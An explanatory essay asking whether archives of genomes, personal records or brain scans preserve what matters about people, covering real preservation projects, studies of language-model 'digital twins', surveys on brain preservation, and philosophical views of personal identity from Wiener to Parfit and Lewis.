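# Does preserving information about people preserve what matters about them?

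## What would be left if only genomes, records and brain scans survived?

Suppose humanity has died out, leaving an archive of everyone alive today. It holds each person's genome, a detailed scan of their brain, and every letter, message, video and medical file that anyone kept about them. An AI system or some later species might still consult it.

Whether anything that mattered about those people has survived is partly an old philosophical question. Theories of personal identity, of what makes death bad, and of how to compare outcomes that contain different people all bear on it. The question is now also practical. Several hundred people have been stored after death in the hope of revival, and engineers have landed a library on the Moon. Anyone who writes a rule against irreversible damage for an AI system also has to decide whether storing people would break it.

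An archive, in this sense, is any store of genomes, records or brain scans that outlasts the people it describes.

### What each kind of archive describes

A genome is the full sequence of a person's DNA, about three billion letters long. It describes a kind of body but doesn't record what the person learned, did or remembered, which is why identical twins can share a genome and still be two people.

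Records are traces of what people wrote, said or did, such as letters, messages, videos and medical files. They describe a life seen from outside, by a camera, a doctor or a friend who kept the letters. A diary shows more of its writer's inner life, but only the parts the writer could put into words and bothered to write down.

A brain scan is a map of a brain's structure, or a preserved brain from which somebody could make one. Because that structure carried the mind, a scan is the only one of the three that might contain a memory its owner never mentioned to anyone. How much any of these archives can hold is partly unsettled.

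### Archives that already exist

Genomes, records and brain scans have all been preserved in some form. The best-known case for genomes dates from September 2024. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), a team led by Peter Kazansky used ultra-fast lasers to write a full human genome into a small disc of a material equivalent to fused quartz. The team expects the disc to keep its data for billions of years. It is stored in the Memory of Mankind archive, a time capsule in a salt cave in Hallstatt, Austria.

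The team hopes the disc could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction, "should science allow". According to the same announcement, nobody can yet make a human being from genetic information alone. The nearest precedent it offers is a synthetic bacterium from 2010. Kazansky describes that sort of work as putting synthesised genetic material into an existing cell, which the disc does not include. Someone would also have to be able to read the disc, so Kazansky's team engraved a visual key on it for a finder who might share no frame of reference with us. Thomas Heinis, a data researcher at Imperial College London, admired the engineering but doubted that the plan was viable, Smithsonian magazine reports.

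Records have travelled further. The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit that builds durable libraries, has been trying to place libraries on the Moon since 2019. The foundation's *Our Missions* lists a 30-million-page library that flew that year on the Israeli lander Beresheet and is "believed to be intact", although Astrobotic, the company that was to carry the next instalment, acknowledges that Beresheet did not land successfully. Astrobotic's own Peregrine lander then failed because of a fuel leak, a month before the American lander Odysseus landed safely with another Arch library aboard, according to TechSpot's *The Odysseus lunar lander's payload included a 30-million page library*. A further instalment is due to fly on Astrobotic's Griffin-1. Arch had expected that flight at the end of 2025, but the lander was still waiting to launch when Gohd (2026), in *Private Griffin moon lander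 gets put to the test*, reported on its trials in late October 2026.

The library that reached the Moon on Odysseus on 22 February 2024 is stored on 16 layers of nickel, partly in digital form and partly as tiny images that a reader needs only a microscope to see. Arch Mission Foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* lists among its contents the English Wikipedia, large collections of language data and the secrets behind David Copperfield's magic tricks, and specifies that the library contains no DNA. These records describe a civilisation much more than the people in it, and someone without a Wikipedia article barely appears in them.

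Sanctuary on the Moon, a French-led project, plans to send both genomes and records to the Moon on 24 sapphire discs, on a mission scheduled for 2027. According to CNRS News' *Reaching for the Moon for the sake of humanity* (2024), four discs will hold the entire genetic code of one man and one woman, and others will cover science, art and World Heritage sites. Most of the data is engraved as pictures, on the assumption that whoever finds the discs, human or not, will at least be able to see.

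Brain scans, in the broad sense that includes preserved brains, have the longest history. James Bedford, the earliest entry in Cryonics Archive's *Complete List of Non-Confidential Cryopreserved Alcor Patients* (Alcor is an American cryonics organisation), has been in storage since 12 January 1967. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) describes two methods that providers now use. One fills the body's tissue with chemicals that limit ice formation, then cools the body. The other uses aldehydes, which stop proteins from decaying by locking them together. Both are meant to preserve the structure that encodes memory and identity. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved by either method.

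Fortune (2024) reported around 500 preserved people worldwide. Life.ru's *Россия заняла второе место в мире по числу замороженных людей* (2026) put the total at 740, including 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia. The increase presumably reflects both new cases and differences in counting.

The complete archive is a thought experiment that assumes far more than real archives hold. They contain a few genomes recorded in a form meant to last, a great deal of reference material, and the brains of fewer than one person in ten million.

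### Six outcomes

An archive's value depends a good deal on what happens to the people it describes and on what anyone later does with it. Describing the possibilities requires two more terms. An emulation is a computer program that models a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Revival means starting a stored person's mental life again, either in a repaired body or as an emulation.

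| Outcome | People alive today | The archive | Who is living afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living outcome | They go on living | It survives as well | The same people, and later their descendants |
| Emulation outcome | Every body dies | It survives, and the scans run at once as emulations | The emulations |
| Delayed revival outcome | They go into storage, with none left living | It survives until someone revives the people in it | Nobody for a time, then the revived |
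| Rebuilt population outcome | Everyone dies | It survives until someone grows new people from the genomes | Nobody for a time, then the new people |
| Storage-only outcome | Everyone dies | It survives, and nobody ever revives or rebuilds anyone from it | Nobody |
| Total loss outcome | Everyone dies | It perishes too | Nobody |

"Nobody" in the last column means no human being and no emulation of one. An AI system might still be running, and in several of these cases one, or something like it, would have to be, because information on a disc in a salt cave cannot produce a person by itself.

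Three of the six futures (delayed revival, a rebuilt population and storage only) can look identical for a very long time, possibly thousands of years. On the day after the last person dies or enters storage, an observer would find the same unused archive in all three, and could not tell from it whether anyone would ever use it.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether an archive preserves what matters about people involves at least three questions: whether the individual survives, whether anyone's life is still going well, and whether humanity goes on. In ordinary times the answers tend to agree, because humanity goes on through individuals who survive from one day to the next and mostly have tolerable lives. When only an archive is left, the answers can differ.

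Two quantities help in assessing whether an individual survives. The revival probability, q, is the chance that anyone ever revives a given stored person. The survival weight, w, is how far the revived copy's life counts as the original person's own future, on a scale from 0 to 1. A w of 1 means that waking as an emulation is, for the person concerned, like waking after an operation, while a w of 0 means that the one who wakes is a new person with a dead person's memories. People who think survival comes in degrees can choose a number in between.

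Surveys of experts have estimated a narrower figure that is easy to mistake for q. In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors, one of whom works for a foundation devoted to this kind of preservation, surveyed 334 American physicians. They asked them to imagine a patient who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain then proved to be intact down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons. The physicians estimated the probability that a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality was still there, so that revival might one day be technically possible. Their median answer was 25.5%. Neuroscientists in an earlier survey, cited in the same paper, gave a median answer of 40% to a similar question about ideal conditions.

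Both numbers concern whether the brain still holds the information in a good case. Actual cases are often worse, because the law makes providers wait until the heart has stopped, and clots may form in the meantime. q also depends on the storage lasting until somebody has worked out how to revive people, and on that somebody wanting to do it. If each of these two further steps had a one-half chance, which is an invented figure, the physicians' 25.5% would fall to about 6%. The true figure could be higher or a great deal lower. With every living person gone, the last step depends entirely on whoever, or whatever, is looking after the archive.

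If q is 6% and w is 1, the person in storage has a 6% chance of waking up. If w is 0, there is still a 6% chance that someone wakes, but no chance that it is the person who went into storage. Better engineering can raise q, but the right value for w also depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers disagree about. In the emulation outcome, the scans run immediately, so q is already 1 and that disagreement is the only one left about survival.

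Whether anyone's life is still going well is a question about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, no matter whose life it is. An idle archive contains no welfare, good or bad, because nobody in it is living through anything. Emulations would have welfare if they were conscious, which is again disputed. Even if people go on living, they may be miserable.

Some people take the survival of humanity to mean that the biological species continues, and others that a civilisation continues with its languages and habits intact. In either sense, humanity can survive without any particular person, as it always has.

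The three answers can differ widely in the rebuilt population outcome. Technology Networks reports that the Southampton crystal holds Kazansky's own DNA as well as a public reference genome. In one version of the outcome, a machine finds the crystal long after the last human has died, along with a much larger stock of genomes, and can grow children from them and raise them. One of the children has Kazansky's genome. The children do well: they make friends, quarrel and have families of their own, and in a few generations there is a human population on Earth again. Many people would say that humanity goes on in this case, or at least that it has resumed, and lives are going well by stipulation.

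But the boy with Kazansky's genome is something like an identical twin born much later, and Kazansky himself is still dead. The boy doesn't remember the laboratory in Southampton, and he would have to learn about lasers from the beginning. Igor Artyukhov, the science director of the Russian cryonics company KrioRus, makes the same point about cloning in the Life.ru item. He says that a genetically identical person would have their own experiences, memories and character, so making one does not bring the earlier person back. Artyukhov objects only to treating a new body as the return of an old person, and he mentions a digital model of the brain as one approach to revival that might work in future.

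The three questions get the same answers in the storage-only and total loss outcomes. On most accounts, no individual has survived, no human life is going well and humanity has ended. Yet many people would feel that total loss was worse, because the letters and the music would be gone too. One possible reason is that a later species might learn something from the archive, which would give it value as a means. Another is that the archive has final value, meaning value for its own sake rather than for what it brings about. Someone who would still prefer the archive to survive, knowing that nobody of any kind would ever open it, seems to be crediting it with final value.

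## How much of a person can a genome, a life's records or a brain scan hold?

Genomes, life records and brain scans differ enormously in size, but size is a poor guide to how much of a person each one holds. A genome takes up less than a gigabyte, while raw images of one human brain would take up around two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

### What a genome leaves open

A human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. A person carries two versions, one from each parent, which doubles the figure. But any two people's sequences match at well over 99% of positions, so someone who already had one human genome could store the next as a list of differences, which would probably fit in the space of a few phone photographs.

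An expert could work out a person's sex and blood group from their genome, and a good deal about their ancestry, looks and disease risk. The genome might also show faint signs of temperament, since identical twins are more alike in temperament than ordinary siblings are. But identical twins have the same genome apart from a few late mutations, so if one became a nurse in Leeds and the other spent thirty years on fishing boats, nobody could tell from the sequence which of them remembers a particular storm, or learn almost anything else that would go into a biography.

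Rough arithmetic supports the same conclusion. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of the connections would take up around 450 terabytes, over half a million times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't contain such a list. It works more like a recipe, and a short recipe can produce something very elaborate, so the size gap is weaker evidence than the twins are.

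### Imitating people from their records

One test of how much of a person's life their records cover is whether someone could use them to predict what the person would say or do next. This is more useful than measuring the records in gigabytes, and language models have made it easy to run. Researchers give a model some material about a living person, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with the person's own. They call such a model a digital twin.

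Park, Zou and colleagues ran the best-known early version in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to policing. The team then put each full transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. The study's well-known 85% accuracy figure is 69% divided by 81%.

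That 85% overstates how much the records capture, because much of it can be reached without them. In a later revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report that always picking the most common answer gets 59.3% right, and that a model given only demographic facts gets 60.4%. A model given the interview and the participant's other survey answers got 72.8%, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The personal material therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between picking the most common answer and asking the person again.

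According to the revision, the interviews stated the answer to only about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. For the remaining half, a model working from the interview alone had to rely on what it had learned about people in general. It could still answer correctly, but only by using information from other people's records.

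The model was worse at predicting decisions about money. The participants played five economic games for real stakes, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict these choices, and it did no better than guessing the average every time. People's accounts of themselves may leave out how they behave when generosity costs them money. Park and colleagues instead attributed the result to the model's tendency to choose more like a profit-maximiser than people do. If they are right, the records may hold more about people than this result suggests.

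Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, were much less impressed by the whole approach. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 of the same people. They scored each twin by how near its answer came to the person's on the response scale:

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy (1 is perfect) |
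|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 |

The last two differ by so little that chance could explain the difference. The full twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but the correlation was still only about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins' answers also varied too little from one twin to the next, and were closer to those of a model given no information about anyone than to those of the people they were meant to imitate.

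Part of the disagreement with Park and colleagues must come from the questions. The General Social Survey covers the same sort of ground as an interview about someone's life, while Peng and colleagues tested things like willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. The choice of model may matter too. When Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own survey, twins with both kinds of material matched their person's answers 73% of the time and a generic model's only 64%. But Peng and colleagues had tried several newer models without much gain.

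Few people leave behind a two-hour sociological interview, but many leave messages, and two 2026 studies each used about ten years of one person's private messages. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages to build several imitations on a small open model. They asked judges to rank the volunteer's real answers among those of the imitations. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real answers. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real answers first most often. Training the model on the messages mostly captured style, while letting it look up old messages helped more with opinions. Including messages more than about eight years old made the imitation slightly worse. Presumably the volunteer had changed, and an archive of a whole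 life would record several different versions of the same person.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a machine imitation of one of the researchers. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and the imitation at once and had to say which was which. Thirteen got it right, but twenty rounds are too few to tell whether the judges were guessing or could really spot the machine two times in three. In ten further rounds, the imitation competed against the researcher's own friends, who were pretending to be the researcher. The judges picked the machine as the researcher in seven of them, so it was at least a respectable mimic.

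But the game gives the players a topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, partly so that neither can ask the other, "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" This makes the game better, but it also rules out the kind of question that would show whether any shared past was there.

Public posts seem to hold less about a person than private messages do. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. Having the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts did not reliably help. The answers often made people with extreme scores look more average than they were.

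*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", and some things are lost more than others. The experiments in *TwinVoice* (2025) found models good at copying how people write but much worse at recalling their memories and keeping their opinions stable. Better models will improve some of this, but no model can recover information that the record doesn't contain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain this limit with a diary. A model trained on someone's diary could pick up the writer's style and views, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one. Many different people could have written the same diary, because it contains far too little information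 to determine the state of the writer's brain.

### The size of a brain scan

In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. Its raw images take up about 1.4 petabytes, and a human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same resolution, the images of a whole brain would need

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes = 1.7 zettabytes.

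Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They also mention compression methods that shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes.

These data sizes depend at least as much on the microscope as on the brain. A microscope that halved the width of every point in the image would produce eight times as much data about the same brain. Similarly, a photograph of a printed page takes up megabytes, while the text on it takes up a couple of kilobytes. The list of connections worked out above would take up 450 terabytes, nearly four million times less than the images it would have to be extracted from. A useful list would also need the strength of each connection and the type of each cell, so 450 terabytes is too low, but nobody knows by how much.

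The images can also be incomplete. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps at this level of detail, capture the shapes of cells very well but hardly any of their chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the images tend not to show which neurotransmitters a cell releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, or how the ion channels are distributed. All of these affect how the circuit behaves.

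That cubic millimetre is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing all the neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The thought experiment in which everyone has been scanned assumes that this cost falls to almost nothing.

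### From a map to something that behaves

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their wiring since 1986. They have since mapped about ten complete worms and can make simulated worms perform particular behaviours in a simulated body. Yet in 2024, neuroscientists' median estimate for when somebody would fully emulate the worm was around 2045. They put a mouse at 2065 and a human at 2125. Those estimates predate two years of rapid progress in AI, which already does much of the tracing of neurons, but they suggest that a wiring map is still far from an emulation.

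A map shows which neurons connect. It doesn't directly show how readily each one fires, or how brain chemicals change a circuit from one hour to the next. Researchers can estimate some of these properties by recording neurons in the living animal and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. But as of Zanichelli and colleagues' September 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell, and recordings and maps from the same individual were extremely rare. Mapping also destroys the brain. Researchers have to record a particular person's brain while that person is alive, so it is too late to record the people already in storage.

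Work on the fruit fly has got further. Zanichelli and colleagues list maps of a whole female brain and, from Berg and colleagues in 2025, a male's whole brain and nerve cord. Models of the whole fly brain now predict which neurons respond, and what some circuits do, when a fly feeds or grooms itself. This is a success for reading function from structure. But Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that the feeding behaviour one such model partly reproduced is instinct, which all healthy flies share. To test whether a map holds something specific to one fly, an experimenter might teach a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and see whether the resulting model avoids the smell while a model of an untrained fly does not.

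An emulation of a person would also have to keep learning. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models partly on whether their connections can change, and put the growth and pruning of connections at the far end of that scale. If its connections couldn't change at all, an emulation might have the person's memories but be unable to form new ones, rather like a patient with severe amnesia.

### Keeping the brain itself

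Storing the brain now and scanning it later means no one has to decide yet which details matter. The neuroscientists in the survey below had to imagine a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which treats the brain with aldehydes and then stores it in the cold. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, it preserves the wiring and the supporting cells, and should also keep proteins and other large molecules roughly in place. But it stops all activity, and the electrical and chemical gradients across the cells run down.

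Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients still have their memories afterwards, which gives some reason to think that long-term memory can survive such an interruption. But when cooled, certain mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, lose the tiny spines that receive signals. The spines grow back in the same places on rewarming. A map of those neurons made while they were cold would presumably show no spines, even though whatever determines where they regrow would still be there. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues use this example to question whether memories are stored only in the positions of spines.

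The best-looking tissue comes from laboratory animals, in which researchers can begin the procedure under deep anaesthesia, while the heart is still beating. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of no country that permits this for people, even for patients who have chosen an assisted death. Waiting until the heart has stopped risks clots and gives cells time to break down. Of the physicians they surveyed, 44.3% thought the law should allow an earlier start for patients who have chosen assisted dying and want it, and 28.8% thought it should not.

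### What neuroscientists and doctors think a preserved brain retains

No one can yet test the whole process from preservation to revival, so much of the public case for preservation rests on the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians, both by the same three authors. The results depend a good deal on what respondents were asked.

| Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Whether the structural basis of long-term memory "primarily consists of lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", with finer molecular detail secondary | 70.5% agreed |
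| Neuroscientists | Whether a sufficiently advanced science could read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, molecules included | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Neuroscientists | The probability that a successfully preserved brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" | Median 41% |
| Neuroscientists | The probability that an emulation made from an animal's structural map, with activity recordings only from other members of its species, could reproduce its long-term memory behaviour | Median 40% |
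| Neuroscientists | The same, with recordings from that very animal as well | Median 62% |
| Physicians | The probability that an ideally preserved patient's brain still holds "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival "may be technologically possible" | Median 25.5% |

Relatively few respondents gave an answer near the 41% median. The answers formed two clusters, one around 10% and the other around 75%, which separates people who think the idea will probably fail from people who think it will probably succeed. Respondents also tended to expect their colleagues to agree with them. Researchers who specialise in memory traces gave a lower median than the rest, 30% against 50%, but so few of them took part that the difference could be due to chance.

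The first two rows show that many more neuroscientists thought memory lies mainly in the wiring than thought anyone could read a memory from a still picture of that wiring. Answers to another question help explain the gap. A majority said that a reader would need to know the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. A well-preserved brain might still have those details, but an electron-microscope scan of it would mostly lack them. Anyone who scanned a brain this way and then discarded it might lose information that most of these experts think a reader would need.

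To recruit neuroscientists, the team emailed 4,125 people whose abstracts had appeared at a computational neuroscience conference and 305 who had published on memory traces and related work, offering gift cards of $20 and $75. Of those they reached, 7.3% of the first group and 12.1% of the second responded, and 230 of the 312 respondents finished. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not preservation, so enthusiasts for preservation were less likely to select themselves.

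The physicians were recruited through Sermo, an online community for verified health professionals, and earned $28 or $43. This survey's title did mention preservation. Doctors who already knew something about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, either because learning about it makes people more confident in it or because people who like the idea read about it. When asked more plainly whether preservation could lead to some form of revival, 27.9% of the physicians found it plausible and 47% found it implausible.

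The authors have a stake in the answers. In a preprint of the neuroscientist survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation and Kendziorra is chief executive and part-owner of the preservation company Tomorrow Biostasis. A grant from CryoDAO, a research association whose board includes Kendziorra, paid for the study. In a blog post about the physicians, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston is open about wanting preservation to work and invites sceptics to use the published data or repeat the survey.

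The ties are more likely to matter for the choice of questions and the description of the results than for the accuracy of the respondents' answers. The blog post, for example, presents the physicians' figure as the probability that preservation will eventually enable revival, but the physicians had judged only whether enough information would remain. According to a footnote in the post, the neuroscientists were not asked whether an emulation would be conscious or would count as the same person.

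### What a perfect reader would still be missing

If a later civilisation could read all of this without error, it could use the genome to grow a body, but it would also need a suitable cell, a womb or a substitute, and about twenty years of somebody's care. The genome also contains no record of what happened to the person after conception.

A reader with the records could predict a great deal of what the person would say to a colleague, but probably less of what they would do when nobody was watching. Thoughts the person kept private would be lost unless they left some trace in what the person did. A clever reader can narrow down the possibilities, but if two different minds would have left exactly the same messages, even the best reader can't tell which one wrote them.

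The brain scan is harder to judge because experts disagree about what information it needs to include. When the neuroscientists were asked what someone reading a static snapshot might also need, 46.5% chose measurements of changing activity, 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 37% chose what its senses took in and how it moved. If those who chose changing activity are right, even a flawless scan of a brain that had already stopped working would lack something that mattered, and no later technology could recover it from the scan alone.

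The second request is easier to meet for people than for mice. A pattern of connections in a brain scan might encode a person's memory of a kitchen in 1974, and a reader who also had the family photographs would have a much better chance of recognising it. A reader with only the photographs would know what the kitchen looked like but would have to guess what it was like to be seven years old in it. An archive that kept scans and records together could therefore hold more than the two would hold apart, although whether even a perfect reconstruction would be the same person is a separate question.

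## If the information survives, does the person survive?

Suppose a brain scan holds everything that mattered about how a woman's brain worked, and somebody runs it four hundred years later. The person who wakes remembers breakfast on the morning of the scan, worries about the same daughter and tells the same jokes. She might be the original woman after a long gap, or someone new with the dead woman's memories. The survival weight, w, expresses the answer as a number, and philosophers who agree on every physical detail of the case still disagree about its value.

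### The person as a pattern

The case for a high value of w starts from the idea that a person is a pattern. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early version in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He noted that food and air become part of the body and later leave it, while the person remains. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," he wrote. Since a pattern can be sent as a message, he thought that sending a person by telegraph was not absurd, though very difficult, partly because a probe going through the whole body would tend to destroy tissue on its way. He also accepted that one individual could split into two, who would share a past and then grow apart.

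The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* repeats the argument from changing matter. It also argues that a small part of a deaf person with a cochlear implant already runs on technology, because the implant does a small part of their hearing.

Both arguments are about replacing a body a little at a time while it keeps working. Someone who thinks that people are living organisms can accept both, because organisms survive such replacement. Neither argument shows that a person could survive losing the whole body at once. Wiener's comparison of the body's individuality to that of a flame doesn't show this either. If you light one candle from another and then blow out the first, it isn't obvious whether the flame has moved or a new one has started.

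### From "recoverable" to "not dead"

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics, based a definition of death on the pattern view. He published it in 1992 and restates it in *Information-Theoretic Death*. By this criterion, a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that nobody could recover them even in principle. Merkle objects that the usual criteria only list the conditions that current medicine can't treat. He compares a dying patient to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the pattern on its disk is still there, and a determined engineer could rebuild the machine with its memory intact. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the pattern, as cremation does to a person's.

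His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A particular brain defines a mind, and a brain is a physical object that obeys physical law.
2. Enough bits can describe any physical object of limited size.
3. So enough bits can describe a mind, much as an MP3 file describes a piece of music.
4. If someone could in principle infer a person's memory and personality from what remains, someone could in principle restore that person to a working state.
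5. A person whom someone could in principle restore is not dead.

In a longer article in Cryonics (1994), Alcor's magazine, Merkle calculated that a device storing 100 bits for every atom in the brain would take up somewhat more than a cubic metre. That is far more detail than anyone needs, but the figure supports his claim that a complete description is physically possible.

Physics can't justify the last step of Merkle's argument, from "not irrecoverable" to "not dead". He quotes a dictionary that defines death as a permanent cessation of all vital functions. Whether a cessation is permanent depends on what happens afterwards, while his own criterion depends on what could happen in principle. In the storage-only outcome, the vital functions of the people in the archive never restart. Those people are dead by the dictionary's definition, but not by Merkle's criterion as long as the archive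 stays readable.

The word "restore" also implies that whoever wakes up is the person who stopped. Suppose a clinic makes a perfect scan of a man and then cremates him. Cremation is Merkle's own example of information-theoretic death, yet someone could infer the man's memory and personality from the scan, so by the same criterion he isn't dead. A committed pattern theorist would probably accept this. But the criterion gives no reason for someone who thinks the man died in the furnace to believe that the file makes a difference.

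The argument that survival depends on information is more convincing when the information is lost. No later technology can then bring the person back (Merkle makes an exception for time travel), so information-theoretic death is a good test of when to give up hope. For people who haven't reached that point, other writers prefer a status between life and death. *Defining Death* describes life as "paused" during some cardiac arrests. In *The Death of Death*, written for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, James Hughes describes a frozen patient whom future medicine could repair as "missing and probably dead, but possibly retrievable".

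### Hayworth's aneurysm patient

In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain preservation, tells the story of a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain. His surgeon offers to cool him to 10°C and stop his heart for an hour, which will also stop all signalling between his neurons. The man decides that nobody could come back from that, refuses, and dies when the aneurysm bursts. Real patients already survive this kind of cooling. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to see anyone who turned down preservation and uploading the way we see this man.

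The operation shows that a person can survive an hour with no brain activity. But the surgeons restart the same brain, so the operation gives little evidence about whether a person could survive as a copy.

In another argument about copies, Hayworth separates the "memory self", a person's whole store of memories, skills and habits of perception, from the "point of view self", whatever the person is experiencing at the moment. The memory self is huge and unique, while the point of view self is tiny and, he argues, contains little that other people don't share. Some stroke patients lose the whole left side of their world without noticing, and Clive Wearing, who lost almost all his memories of past events, could still play the piano or make small talk as if nothing were missing. Hayworth concludes that people have no constant, special feeling of being themselves that a copy would lack. Copying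 preserves the memory self, and running the copy produces a new point of view.

Even if he is right about the feeling, two experiences can be exactly alike and still be separate experiences. Someone who fears death may fear that this stream of experience will end, and it is no comfort that its contents were never very distinctive. Hayworth partly concedes this. He writes that science gives us facts and that each of us has to decide what to identify with, so his neuroscience alone can't settle the value of w.

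### Parfit's replicas

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the pattern view its most careful defence, although he wasn't writing about archives. In his best-known case, you step into a booth on Earth, where a scanner destroys your body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars receives the data by radio and uses new matter to build an exact replica that remembers stepping into the booth.

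In a later version of the story, the scanner doesn't destroy your body, and you can talk to your replica on Mars. Then a doctor tells you that the scanner has damaged your heart and that you have a few days to live. People who accepted the first trip as a way of travelling often feel that the replica is now somebody else, even though the machine on Mars did the same thing both times.

Parfit explained survival in terms of psychological connections. A woman is directly connected to her earlier self when, for example, she remembers on Tuesday what she saw on Monday, or carries out a plan she made then. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connection. An old man who remembers nothing of being seven can still be continuous with the boy he was, because he remembers being thirty, and at thirty he remembered being seven.

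Theories of this kind differ over what has to cause the links. One version requires the normal cause, which is the continued existence of the same brain, so the replica isn't the original person. Another allows any reliable cause, and a third allows any cause. Parfit thought the cause didn't much matter as long as the effect was the same. He compared the replica's memories to sight through an artificial eye, which would be just as good as ordinary sight even though its cause is unusual.

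Parfit's argument that identity isn't what matters uses a different case, in which surgeons put each half of your brain into a new body. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lays out the reasoning. You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain, and people have survived the loss of half a brain, so you would presumably also survive if surgeons moved only one half. If they move both halves successfully, it is hard to see how the second success could turn your survival into death. But the two people who wake up are different people, so you can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to think you are one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that your relation to each of them contains everything worth wanting in ordinary survival. Since that relation can't be identity, he took it to be continuity.

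*Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971) adds that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree. If so, a w of 0.4 makes sense. It would describe someone whose relation to the later person is weaker, perhaps because half the memories were lost.

Psychological continuity requires someone with a mental life at each of the times it connects. Remembering needs someone who had the experience and someone who now recalls it, and an intention needs someone to act on it. If a woman enters storage in 2030 and wakes in 2430, Parfit's relation can hold between her in 2030 and the woman who wakes, with the stored scan as part of the cause. During the four centuries in between, the file has no memories in the relevant sense, because nobody is recalling anything, and it has no mental life for hers to be continuous with. If nobody ever runs the file, her psychological continuity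 stops in 2030. So even on the theory most favourable to archives, she does not survive if the file is only stored.

A scan can also produce many copies. If somebody runs one woman's scan a thousand times, Parfit's reasoning suggests that her relation to each copy contains what matters. One such copy is already enough, so having a thousand doesn't imply that she has survived a thousand times or that anyone should add up the values of w.

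### Two ways to keep identity

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that common sense and Parfit could both be right. He treated a person as a series of stages spread out over time, and argued that in a branching case there were two people all along who shared their early stages, like two roads that run together before they divide. Each person survives as one of the branches, so identity and continuity always coincide.

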